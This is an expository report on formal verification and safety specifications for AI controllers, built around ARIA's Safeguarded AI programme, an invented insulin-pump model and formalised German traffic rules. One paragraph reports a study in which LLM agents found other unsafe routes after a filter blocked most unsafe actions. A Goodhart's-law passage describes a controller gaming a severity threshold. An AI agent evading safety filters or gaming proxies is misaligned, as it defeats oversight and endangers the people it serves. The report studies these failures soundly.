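| Petri net | Two processes never take the same resource, or the process never gets stuck | The basic form has no times or probabilities |
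| MDP | The highest probability of a bad outcome over all open choices | The number of states multiplies with each added variable |
| Hybrid automaton | Every trajectory from a range of starting values stays in a safe region | No algorithm works for all such models, so tools often overestimate what the system can reach and may fail to prove a safe system safe |
| Probabilistic program | An estimate from many runs, or exact bounds in some restricted languages | Rare events need many runs, and each run follows only one of the open choices |

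The last row matters for a 1% limit because estimating a risk of 0.6% by simulation, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, takes about 24,000 independent runs. If the model leaves the patient's choices open, somebody also has to decide what the patient does in each run. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) avoid simulation for a restricted language. Its programs can contain both random draws and Knightian choices, which have no probabilities, so a program describes a set of distributions instead of a single one. Liell-Cock and Staton translate the draws and choices into yes-or-no variables in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of a program's possible outcomes, and treat the two differently only when they calculate the result.

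### The insulin model with ranges

A small Markov model with invented numbers shows how the ranges affect a proof. Each hour, the patient is in one of three states: normal, low or severe.

- From normal, the patient becomes low with probability *a*, between 0.01 and 0.03.
- From low, the patient returns to normal with probability *b*, between 0.85 and 0.95.
- From low, the patient becomes severe with probability *c*, between 0.005 and 0.02.

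Otherwise the patient stays in the same state. The model has no transitions out of the severe state, because the specification only covers whether the patient reaches it within 24 hours.

Let xₖ be the probability of reaching severe within *k* hours from normal, and yₖ the same probability from low. Both are 0 when *k* is 0. After that,

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − a)·xₖ + a·yₖ

yₖ₊₁ = b·xₖ + (1 − b − c)·yₖ + c

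The first line covers the two things that can happen to a normal patient in the next hour, and the second covers the three that can happen to a low one. With the worst values in each range, x₁ is 0 and y₁ is 0.02. Then x₂ is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, and x₃ is 0.97 × 0.0006 + 0.03 × 0.0226 = 0.00126. Continuing to 24 hours gives the last column of this table.

| Values | a | b | c | Risk of severe within 24 hours |
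|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.12% |
| Midpoints | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0125 | 0.61% |
| Worst case | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.52% |

An analyst who enters only the midpoints correctly proves that the risk is 0.61% and certifies the controller. But the experts gave only ranges, and across those ranges the risk could be anywhere from 0.12% to 1.52%, the top of which exceeds the limit. The highest risk is 2.5 times the midpoint result, although none of the worst values looks alarming on its own. The worst *a* is 1.5 times its midpoint and the worst *c* is 1.6 times, but the two multiply, and slower recovery raises the risk further.

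The check failed because the experts don't yet know enough to rule out the danger, so the controller may still be safe. They can use the model to decide which number to study next. If better data brought the upper limit for *c* down to its midpoint, the worst case would fall to 0.96% and the controller would pass. Doing the same for *a* instead would give 1.02%, and the controller would narrowly fail. Raising the lower limit for *b* to its midpoint would still leave 1.44%, so a study of how quickly patients recover would be a poor use of money.

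Even the worst case can be relied on only if the ranges contain the true values. If they are experts' 90% ranges, each has a 10% chance of missing the true value, and the chance that at least one of the three misses could be as high as 30%.

A model with ranges like these is an *interval model*, or an interval MDP if it also has actions. The verifier looks for the worst distribution that fits the ranges and adds up to 1. For a patient who is low, staying low has an implied range of 0.03 to 0.145. The verifier first sets every move to the bottom of its range, which adds up to 0.885, then gives the remaining 0.115 to the worst destinations first. Severe gets 0.015, which brings it to its upper limit, and staying low gets the other 0.1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, notes that this step has an efficient solution. The survey's definition requires every possible move to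 have a lower limit above zero, so the analyst can't leave open whether a move can happen.

The method also treats the ranges for different states as independent. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) calls such models rectangular, and interval MDPs always have this property. In practice, the uncertainties are often linked. Suppose a clinic finds that patients who often become low rarely become severe, so no patient has both the worst *a* and the worst *c*. The interval model can't include this link, so its 1.52% is higher than the risk for any real patient. The analyst could link the two numbers, but the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) show that uncertainty sets without this independence can make the optimisation much harder. Ignoring the link is safe for the patient, but a good controller may fail the check as a result.

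### How much detail to keep

Three states are very few for a model of a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. A coarser model can make verification easier but may predict less accurately. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a server, where a model for checking response times needs to include the queue length but can leave out the storage space.

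Leaving detail out is safe if the coarse model still allows everything that the detailed one does. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a *sound abstraction* and define it with three maps:

- f: X → ΔX describes the detailed dynamics. It takes an exact state and returns a probability distribution over the next exact state.
- a: X → 𝒫A takes an exact state and returns the coarse states that can stand for it.
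- g: A → ΔA describes the coarse dynamics.

The abstraction is sound if *f*∘*a* ⪯ *a*∘*g*, where the left-hand map in each pair comes first. On the left of the inequality, the detailed model *f* simulates the body for an hour, and *a* then labels the result as normal, low or severe. On the right, *a* labels the patient's starting state, and the coarse model *g* then runs for an hour. The inequality holds if the second route allows everything that the first can produce, so an upper limit on risk in the coarse model also holds in the detailed one. In an interval model, *g* returns a set of distributions, which must include the distribution from the first route.

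Averages generally fail this condition. Suppose one patient has a glucose level of 9 millimoles per litre and almost no active insulin, and so has practically no chance of being low in an hour. Another is at 4.5 with some insulin still active, and has a 20% chance. Both count as normal. The range of 0.01 to 0.03 may well be right as an average over many hours, but neither patient's risk falls within it. To be sound, the three-state model would need a range of about 0 to 0.2 for *a*. Its worst case would then rise to about 8%, and no controller could lower it.

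The usual remedy is to split the state that covers too much. Say the analyst divides normal into "comfortable" and "borderline", and the experts agree on these limits for each hour:

- A comfortable patient becomes borderline with probability at most 0.05 and never goes straight to low.
- A borderline patient becomes low with probability at most 0.2 and comfortable with probability at least 0.7.
- A low patient becomes borderline with probability at least 0.85 and severe with probability at most 0.02.

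The worst case over 24 hours is now 0.64% for a patient who starts out comfortable, and the controller passes. For a patient who starts out borderline, it is about 1.2%. The three-state model could not have shown this difference. The clinicians can now require that the controller take over only when the patient is comfortable.

More splitting usually gives tighter results, but it soon requires more numbers than a panel can supply. Forty bands of glucose, twenty of active insulin, twelve for the time since the last meal and two for exercise make 19,200 states. At that size, the analyst has to calculate the ranges from equations, such as those of a hybrid automaton, and ask the experts about the equations instead. The soundness proof covers only the detailed model *f*, and checking whether *f* matches real patients requires data.

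### Leaving people's choices open

The patient is the hardest part of the system to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and they say such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, so that the model leaves the person's choices open, though each choice can still have random effects.

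Probabilities for people's choices can also become wrong because the controller changes how people behave. A patient who counted carbohydrates carefully with the old pump may become careless once the new one seems to cope. Records from before the change would then give the wrong probabilities, but a model that allowed for careless counting from the start would still cover the patient.

Allowing for every possible behavior makes the result more cautious. In the three-state model with its midpoint values, suppose an hour of exercise raises the chance of going from normal to low blood sugar from 0.02 to 0.08. If the analyst predicts that the patient exercises for one hour a day, the risk of severe low blood sugar within 24 hours is about 0.69%. If the patient may exercise in any hour, the verifier has to include a patient who exercises for all 24. The risk is then 2.3%, and the controller fails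 because of a case that doesn't occur in practice.

In a more detailed model, the verifier also has to check the case of a patient who always starts exercising when the most insulin is active. This treats the patient as an opponent who knows everything about the controller, although real patients mostly want to stay well.

Limiting the open choices can remove much of this caution. If the patient may exercise for at most three hours a day, at any time, the worst case is about 0.85% and the controller passes. The model then needs four copies of each state to track how many hours the patient has used. The three-hour limit also becomes an assumption of the proof, so clinicians have to agree that it is realistic, and somebody has to notice when a patient exceeds it.

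Safety work should start with everything a person could do and rule out an action only when a domain expert can explain why the person won't take it. It shouldn't rely on a single predicted behaviour, however accurate the prediction is on average.

### Joining models together

Few people know enough to model a whole system. The pump's manufacturer can model the pump, a sensor company can model the sensor, and endocrinologists can model the body. PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic models, has a modelling language in which each part is a module with its own variables, and modules that share an action carry it out together. Combining modules multiplies their numbers of states, so adding a sensor with three states and a pump with four to a body model with 19,200 produces a model with 230,400.

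Calinescu and colleagues try to avoid building one huge model. Their framework, ULTIMATE, solves separate models and passes the results between them, and the models can be of different types. Their example is a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat, and it needs four models:

- A continuous-time Markov chain describes how the arm picks up the coat, and gives the probability that it succeeds within 90 seconds.
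- A Markov chain describes a monitor that uses two machine-learned classifiers, one fast and one more accurate, to judge whether the person is content.
- Another Markov chain describes the controller that decides how often to use each classifier.
- A partially observable MDP describes the dressing itself. The robot can't observe directly whether the person is content, and it has to choose between dressing quickly and dressing slowly.

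The picking model passes its success probability to the dressing model. ULTIMATE has to solve the monitor and its controller together, because the choice of classifier affects the accuracy, which in turn affects the choice. Some numbers, such as how often the arm succeeds at a given peg, come from outside the models, and the framework can estimate them from experts' knowledge or data.

Each number that passes between models must mean the same thing in both. In the monitor's model printed by Calinescu and colleagues, the person starts out content or not content with probability 0.5 each. The query computes the probability that the person is content *and* the monitor recognises this, so a perfect monitor would get 0.5. The paper describes the result as the probability of a correct prediction *when* the person is content, which for a perfect monitor is 1. Anyone who reuses the number with that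 meaning has to double it first. A verifier would not catch the error, because the uncorrected figure is still a valid probability.

A hidden cause shared by several parts can do more damage. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Suppose a patient wears two glucose sensors on the same arm, and the controller withholds insulin overnight only if both read low. Each sensor reads falsely low on one night in 100. If the sensors were independent, both would do so on one night in 10,000.

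But a child who sleeps on that arm presses on both sensors. If this happens on one night in 200 and always lowers both readings, it accounts for about half of each sensor's failures and nearly all of the joint ones. The sensors then fail together on about one night in 200, fifty times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The model of each sensor is correct, and the error comes only from multiplying their failure probabilities.

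An analyst who suspects a shared cause of failure can add it to the model as a variable that affects both parts, so it helps to ask experts about common causes while they draw the graph. If the analyst can't name the cause, they should not multiply the failure probabilities. Without an assumption about how the failures are related, they can conclude only that the sensors fail together on at most one night in 100. In a case like this, wearing the sensors on different arms may strengthen the proof more than further analysis would.

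The robot could have the same problem. Calinescu and colleagues mention that lighting affects how well the arm picks up the coat. Poor light may well make the monitor less accurate too, and a single success probability passed from one model to the next can't represent this shared dependence on lighting. Liell-Cock and Staton's language names each Knightian choice and tracks which parts of a program use it, so an analyst can state whether two parts depend on the same unknown or different ones.

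Ammann wants to build one mathematical foundation for writing and combining all the kinds of model in this section. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. A common foundation would make it easier to join a Petri net of a supply chain to differential equations for a refrigerator. The people joining them would still have to notice that one power cut can stop both the refrigerator and the trucks' charging points.

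### What ARIA's teams have modelled

Most of ARIA's theory work concerns languages for writing models rather than models of particular fields. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, on subjects including Petri nets, probabilistic programs and the certification of AI agents. ULTIMATE is one of the active projects, and Staton leads another. The dressing robot shows what these languages can do, but the application teams build the models of working industries.

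ARIA funded nine of those teams. Its call for them gave energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunication networks as examples. A team at Oxford worked on energy in a project called SAGEflex, which concerns the batteries, heat pumps and electric cars at the edge of the power grid. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page lists the project's dates as February 2025 to May 2026. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page by PSAL Oxford, the power-systems group that ran the project, learning software could coordinate millions of these devices, but grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

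*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) describes the project's main published model, which covers 1,000 homes on a standard test network. Each home has solar panels, ordinary demand and one controllable device: a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. A separate neural network controls each device using only local information. During training, an explicit model of the three-phase electrical network calculates how the homes' combined behaviour affects voltages, and the software adjusts the neural networks to reduce violations of the electrical network's limits.

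The device models are short enough for an engineer to check. For a battery, the model adds the commanded energy, after losses, to the energy already stored, and limits the result to the range between empty and full. It then uses the change in stored energy to calculate the power the battery drew. Suppose a 10 kilowatt-hour battery holds 9.5, and its controller commands 2 kilowatts for half an hour at 90% efficiency. That would bring the stored energy to 10.4 kilowatt-hours, so the model caps it at 10 and calculates an average draw of 1.1 kilowatts. Zhou and colleagues fitted the efficiency curves to measurements because the usual assumption of constant efficiency can make simulations very inaccurate.

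The heat-pump model applies a similar cut-off to indoor temperature, on the assumption that a feedback controller keeps every home within its comfort range. This is convenient for training but would make a safety proof misleading. On a very cold night, an underpowered heat pump can't keep a house warm, yet the model would still put the indoor temperature at the bottom of the comfort range. A proof that no home in the model gets too cold would therefore hold whatever the neural networks did. To check that property, an analyst would have to use the temperature from before the cut-off, which the model also calculates.

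Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, three to five times faster than comparable gradient-based methods. On test data from outside the training set, GradMAP had among the lowest costs and the fewest violations of the methods Zhou and colleagues compared. These are good engineering results from an explicit world model, but test results fall well short of a proved bound on the first section's scale for verifiers. SAGEflex also aimed to connect its software to ARIA's gatekeeper, but PSAL Oxford's list of key outputs includes no such result. The other output on the list concerns AI data centres that help stabilise the grid by limiting the power of their chips.

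The start-up HASH leads SAILS, a supply-chain project. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and, ARIA reports, built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. HASH has also made an editor and simulator for Petri nets. Its founder, Dei Vilkinsons, says in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that this tool feeds into the programme's toolkit.

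In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), Vilkinsons says that a supply chain that appears to have 10 steps may really have 50, with 20 branches and several rules for escalating problems. Company records often omit the decisions that determine how the process works, so the team depends on experts to supply them. As with the two "normal" patients, the simpler description leaves out exceptions that a sound abstraction would have to cover. HASH and ARIA describe pilots with industrial partners but don't report how accurate the models are or what anyone has proved with them.

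There is less evidence from other fields. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes another Oxford team's plan to model business processes and check them with PRISM, but reports no results. ARIA's programme pages present clinical trials and telecommunications as possible applications but describe no finished model of either.

ARIA has since cancelled the second phase of this work, which would have funded further applications to physical systems. The first-phase projects may run to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few of them.

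## Writing the safety specification

Before a verifier can use a requirement such as "the chance of severe low blood sugar within 24 hours must not exceed 1%", someone must rewrite it as a formula made of labels and numbers from the world model. Most specifications of this kind use *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

### Two formulas read aloud

The limit for the insulin controller is short:

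P≤0.01 [ F≤24 severe ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. "Severe" is the label of a state in the model. F stands for "finally" and means that whatever follows it becomes true at some point. The subscript ≤24 limits this to the next 24 steps. P≤0.01 requires the probability of the event in brackets to be at most 0.01. The whole formula therefore means that the probability of reaching a severe state within 24 steps is at most 1%. If the model leaves the patient's choices open, the limit must hold for every way of making them. The language is probabilistic computation tree logic, one of the options that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for safety specifications.

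Writing the formula requires decisions that the sentence left open. The 24 is a number of steps, so it means 24 hours only in a model with hourly steps. If an engineer changes the model to five-minute steps without updating the formula, the formula will cover only two hours.

The sentence also doesn't settle when the 24 hours begin. The formula applies to the state in which the controller takes over. A clinician might have meant that the risk over the next 24 hours should never exceed 1% at any moment, which is a different formula:

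P≥1 [ G ( P≤0.01 [ F≤24 severe ] ) ]

G stands for "globally" and means "at every step from now on". No controller can meet this formula in the models of the previous section, because a patient who is already low may have a 2% chance of becoming severe in the next hour alone. A compromise is to apply the limit only at steps when the patient is comfortable, by replacing the part in round brackets with "comfortable ⇒ P≤0.01 [ F≤24 severe ]". The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". The controller meets this version in the model that separates comfortable from borderline patients, with a worst case of 0.64%. All three formulas are fair readings of the same sentence, so a clinician has to choose between them.

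The second example is about keeping a safe distance on a motorway. It uses *signal temporal logic*, which can compare measured quantities such as speeds and distances, here with an added operator for the past:

G ( same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in ⇒ gap − d > 0 )

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". O[0,3] means "at some point in the last three seconds", and cut_in marks the moment the other car starts to cut in. In words, the formula is "at every moment, if another car is ahead in the same lane and did not start to cut in during the last three seconds, then the gap to it is larger than d". The safe distance d depends on both cars' speeds.

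Because the logic works with numbers, it can also give a margin. For the part "gap − d > 0" on its own, the margin is the smallest value of gap − d in the recording. A margin of 2 means the car always had at least two metres to spare, and a margin of −0.5 means it was half a metre too close at its worst.

### Patterns for common requirements

Temporal logic formulas quickly become unreadable. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, give the example of a requirement that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. Writing this in a standard temporal logic takes five nested "until" operators. The paper proposes starting from a catalogue of common requirements with ready-made formulas.

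| Pattern | Example for the insulin pump |
|---|---|
| Absence: something never happens | The pump never gives more than 10 units at once |
| Universality: something is always true | Active insulin stays below a cap |
| Existence: something happens at least once | The pump tests itself before its first dose |
| Bounded existence: something happens a limited number of times | At most two correcting doses between meals |
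| Precedence: one thing happens only after another | A correcting dose only after a new sensor reading |
| Response: one thing always leads to another | If the sensor goes silent, the alarm sounds |

Two more patterns extend precedence and response to sequences of events. Each pattern also has a scope, which is the part of the run where it applies. The scope can be the whole run or only the part before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another.

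The last two scopes are easy to confuse. Suppose the pump must not give a correcting dose after the sensor stops sending readings and before they resume. With the "between" scope, this rule applies only if the readings do resume, so if the sensor has failed permanently, the pump may keep giving correcting doses. With the "after–until" scope, the rule applies as soon as the readings stop, whether or not they resume, which is what a clinician would want.

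To find out how much the catalogue covered, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields from hardware to avionics, and found that 92% fitted a pattern they had already proposed. This is encouraging, but the specifications came from published papers, researchers who used verification tools, and students on Dwyer's own course. According to the Property Specification Patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, the call for examples asked for requirements that existing tools might verify. The sample was therefore unlikely to include requirements that nobody had managed to formalise, which are the ones a clinician or lawyer would most need help with.

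The 1999 patterns also have no clock times or probabilities. A requirement that the alarm sounds is of little use to a sleeping patient unless it also sets a deadline of, say, 15 minutes. According to *Expressing Specification Patterns with TILCO*, Konrad and Cheng extended the catalogue to real-time requirements in 2005. The insulin limit is an absence pattern with both a deadline and a probability.

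### German traffic law as formulas

One of the most complete published examples comes from driving. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, formalised rules for German motorways. They drew on the national traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They think traffic law is usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. An autonomous car records its surroundings, so it can follow much more exact rules and document its compliance.

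The group works in four steps. They collect everything in the legal sources that bears on a rule, then rewrite the rule in precise ordinary language, stating when it applies. Next they define the building blocks, such as "is in the same lane", and finally they combine these into a logical formula. Lawyers can check the ordinary-language version without reading any logic.

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) separated the structure of a rule from the meaning of its terms. They first wrote the rule with "safe distance" as an undefined term, then replaced the term with a concrete definition and used a theorem prover to verify that step. A lawyer can then dispute the definition without having to revisit the whole formula.

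Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extended the work to intersections, with help from robotics lawyers at the University of Würzburg. The two papers turn vague terms into numbers like these:

| Term | Definition in the formula |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at no more than 10 km/h |
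| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Braking abruptly, with no vehicle ahead | Slowing by more than 2 metres per second squared |
| Impeding traffic | Driving at least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing still for three seconds, within a metre of the line |
| Endangering another vehicle at an intersection | Making it brake within 15 metres, being in its path less than one second before it arrives, or entering the path less than half a second after it |

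The papers cite laws, rulings and legal commentaries as sources for the rules, but they describe the numbers as user-defined parameters. Another team could read the same rulings and choose different numbers.

The safe distance shows how much can depend on such a choice. The formula is

d = v²/(2b) + v·t − w²/(2c)

where v is the car's own speed, b its strongest braking, t its reaction time, w the speed of the car ahead and c that car's strongest braking. It adds the car's own braking distance to the distance it covers while reacting, then subtracts the braking distance of the car ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues use b = 10 and c = 10.5 metres per second squared, and t = 0.3 seconds. If both cars drive at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, d is 45 + 9 − 42.9, about 11 metres. The German rule of thumb for human drivers, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54.

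Eleven metres may be enough for a car with good brakes and a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds. If worn tyres reduce the car's braking deceleration, b, from 10 to 7 m/s², it needs 30 metres. The value of b is therefore a claim about the world, and in Jackson's scheme it belongs in the domain knowledge, *E*, rather than in the specification. A verifier that takes b = 10 from the formula will not detect that the tyres are worn.

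### Testing the rules on human drivers

The group checked the motorway rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds. Of the vehicles, 62.92% kept the safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed rules and 99.17% obeyed the rule against passing on the right. Only 36.56% obeyed every rule tested.

The low compliance figures could reflect real violations, since many people do drive too close and too fast, or a badly chosen number in the formula. The recordings alone can't show which it is. Somebody with legal training would have to look at a sample of the flagged vehicles and decide whether each one broke the law. The perfect scores for the rules on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes are not much help either, because the situations those rules cover never occurred in the recordings.

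At two intersections with traffic signs, almost all drivers gave way as the formulas required, and about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule. Those who broke the stop-sign rule mostly rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on or just beyond it. The stop-sign result is more informative because it shows a specific habit that a police officer would recognise. The group also wrote test scenes by hand for situations missing from the recordings, such as a car that fails to give way.

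A test of this kind may also catch errors in the logic. The motorway paper prints its definition of unnecessary braking in the form "if the car is slowing down, then …". It defines "if a then b" as "not a, or b", so every car that isn't slowing down meets the definition, and the rule, read literally, forbids driving at a steady speed. But 94.93% of the recorded vehicles passed, so the group's software presumably uses the intended "and".

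The published intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams, police officers' signals and blocked views, and the paper states that they cover only the central part of the law. A proof that a car obeys these formulas therefore doesn't show how it will behave toward a child on a crossing.

Later work has added to the formulas and found new uses for them. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) uses the logic itself to describe where vehicles are relative to each other, which most earlier work left to separate definitions. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) turns rules into timed automata (state machines with clocks) and proposes running them side by side to find conflicting rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning for Automated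 Driving* (2025) lists recent papers that use traffic rules to plan a car's path or train its driving software. Formalising the rules is still slow, and Manas (2023) notes that it takes expertise in both driving and logic.

### Clinical protocols

Medicine also has written rules, in the form of protocols and guidelines. Protocure, a European research project of the early 2000s, formalised two of them, one for jaundice in newborns and one for type 2 diabetes. The researchers rewrote each in Asbru, a language for treatment plans that can record the intention behind a plan as well as its steps. They then translated the result for KIV, an interactive theorem prover. The project aimed to improve the protocols, and the rewriting exposed ambiguous terms, missing information and inconsistencies in them.

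An invented instruction for pump users shows how easily such problems arise: "If glucose remains high after a correction, check ketones and consider an injection. Do not repeat corrections too soon." (Ketones are acids that build up when the body has too little insulin.)

Some of the wording is ambiguous. "High" needs a threshold, and "remains" needs a duration that allows for the time insulin takes to work. The text also gives no instruction for a patient who has run out of test strips. And the two sentences can conflict. If ketones are dangerously high an hour after a correction, the first sentence suggests an injection and the second may forbid it. An experienced nurse would resolve these problems without noticing them, which is why the text could stay in use for years.

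"Consider" is the hardest word to formalise, because a patient who considers an injection and decides against it has still followed the instruction. The analyst can instead require the controller to display a prompt within five minutes of a high ketone result. The world model then allows any response from the patient.

### Words without a fixed boundary

More research could establish how long insulin takes to work, but it would not help the analyst define words such as "reasonable", "careful" or "endanger". Lawyers call these words *open-textured*: people agree about clear cases, but no definition written in advance settles all the others. Legislators often choose such words so that a court can decide each case later, once it knows the facts.

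The Munich group sets a computer-checkable threshold for how much faster a car may drive when passing on the right. Most people who pass on the right have no exact number in mind, but a route planner that saves time by doing so could drive 19.9 km/h faster than the lane to its left every time and never break the rule. The threshold may have been a sensible way to judge human drivers, whose speeds vary for many reasons, and still be a bad constraint for an optimiser.

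Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem about harm. "Harm" is vague, so specifications use proxies that are easier to measure. These can match people's judgement well until something optimises against them (Goodhart's law), and stronger optimisers require more accurate proxies. Suppose the insulin specification counts an episode as severe only if glucose stays below 3 millimoles per litre for 15 minutes. A controller rewarded for low average glucose could let it fall to 2.9 for 14 minutes, several times a night, without any of these episodes counting as severe.

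A list of forbidden actions can be a poor proxy for a safe outcome. Some evidence for this comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which a filter blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, so the figures may not carry over to other agents.

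There are a few alternatives to a bare threshold:

- The specification can be stricter than the word requires. A car that always keeps 54 metres away at 108 km/h satisfies almost any view of "safe distance", but on a busy motorway other drivers will keep moving into the gap.
- A neural network can learn to recognise the concept from people's judgements, and the formula can use its output. This is level 4 on the scale for specifications, and the proof then depends on the network being right.
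- The specification can describe the whole system instead of the difficult part. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian, but "the car never touches a pedestrian" is fairly easy to write down.

The last option is usually the best when it's available, because it removes the vague word from the specification. It moves the difficulty into the world model, which must now describe how often and in what conditions the car's cameras miss people, but engineers can at least measure that.

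### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Legal rules usually have exceptions, often set out in a different paragraph or a court ruling. In the Munich formulas, each exception becomes another condition. The ban on passing on the right has three exceptions. It doesn't apply if the car is only slightly faster than queued, slow or congested traffic to its left, if a broad line separates the lanes, or if the car is on an access ramp beside freely moving traffic. Every new exception changes the formula, so the verifier has to check the controller again.

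Exceptions also prevent conflicts between rules. If another car cuts in, the safe-distance rule requires the driver to restore the gap, which may take hard braking, but another rule forbids braking abruptly without reason. The group therefore allows hard braking when the gap is too small. For intersections, the group gives each traffic sign a priority number and compares the numbers to decide who goes first. If a road has several signs, a second number determines which one applies.

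Some conflicts are in the law itself. Where no signs apply, German drivers must give way to traffic from the right. If four cars reach such a crossing at once, each has another car on its right, so none may enter. People solve this by waving someone through. A controller that exactly follows a formal version of this rule will wait, and a verifier will correctly report that it never breaks the rule.

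Writing an exception for every combination of rules is impractical, so some researchers rank the rules instead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a *rulebook* for driving, an idea from Andrea Censi and colleagues. One behaviour is better than another if, for each rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule. Suppose a lorry has broken down in a lane with a solid line beside it. Crossing the line breaks a rule about markings, waiting behind the lorry for an hour breaks one about blocking traffic, and squeezing past a mechanic at 50 km/h breaks one about endangering people. If endangering people ranks highest and blocking traffic ranks above markings, the car should cross the line once the other lane is clear.

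The ranking can be partial, with some rules left unranked against each other. This accurately reflects cases where people haven't agreed on an order, but the rulebook then doesn't resolve conflicts between those rules. With a ranking, the verifier has to show that the car breaks a lower-ranked rule only when every alternative would be worse, rather than that it never breaks a rule. This requires comparing the car's behaviour with everything else it could have done.

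The insulin controller has the same kind of conflict. If the specification limits both the risk of low blood sugar and the time spent with high blood sugar, there may be patients for whom no controller can meet both limits. Verification can show that the limits conflict, but not which one should be relaxed.

### Who chooses the 1%?

It helps to separate questions that evidence could settle, such as whether a controller's risk is below 1%, from questions about values, such as whether a 1% risk is acceptable. An analyst who types 0.01 into a formula as the risk limit has decided that a 1% risk is acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

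A 1% daily limit is also less strict than it looks. If the risk is exactly 1% every day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one severe episode in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. Keeping the yearly risk to 1% would require a daily limit of about 0.003%, or one day in 36,000. People who would accept a 1% daily risk might well refuse a 97% yearly risk, although both describe the same controller. Whoever chooses the limit should see both figures.

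Another choice is whether the formula limits the average risk across patients or each patient's own risk, which is a question of fairness as much as mathematics. Suppose the daily risk is 0.5% for nine patients in ten and 5% for the tenth. The average is 0.95%, which meets the 1% limit, but the tenth patient faces five times that limit.

A regulator could set the limit. It has legal authority, can apply the same standard to every manufacturer and can compare the pump with other medical devices, but it has little contact with the people who live with the result. A professional body of endocrinologists understands both kinds of harm much better, though its members may give more weight to the emergencies they treat than to the sleep patients lose to alarms.

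The people affected could also deliberate and decide on the risk criteria. Dalrymple and colleagues favour this in principle, as their definition of a guarantee asks for risk criteria that ideally come from "collective deliberation". They also mention the *societal risk curve*, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. The group would use such a curve to set separate limits for a brief episode at home, a hospital stay and a death.

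Who bears the risk should affect who decides how much risk is acceptable. A medical pump mostly endangers its user, so there is a good case for letting each patient choose a limit within a range the regulator sets. That argument doesn't apply to a self-driving car, because pedestrians would bear part of the risk its owner chose.

Groups then have to combine their members' views. Ammann includes this problem in the part of ARIA's programme on socio-technical integration, which looks for ways for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications. If the group has to choose only one number, taking the median is a fairly good method. Suppose five members want limits of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and each prefers options closer to their own. The median, 1%, beats any other limit in a majority vote. The member who wants 5% could raise the average, 1.72%, by asking for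 10%, but this would not change the median.

Majority voting can fail when a specification has to trade off several goals, as real ones do. Suppose a panel has three groups of equal size. People who live alone care most about avoiding low blood sugar, endocrinologists about average glucose, and shift workers about having few alarms at night. The table shows how much each group would gain from four candidate specifications, compared with keeping the old pump.

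| Specification | People who live alone | Endocrinologists | Shift workers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 1 | 32 |
| Y | 1 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Z | 4 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| W | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 42.9 |

Two of the three groups prefer X to Z, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer Y to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle. W loses to each of the others by two to one.

Ammann is interested in quantitative bargaining solutions as an alternative. The best-known one, John Nash's, picks the option with the highest product of gains. Here that is W, the only option that leaves no group with almost nothing. A group can't change the result by doubling all its numbers, since every product would double too. But choosing the method is another decision about values, because the result depends on what happens if the groups fail to agree. A group that is content with the old pump has less to gain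 from an agreement and more power to hold out.

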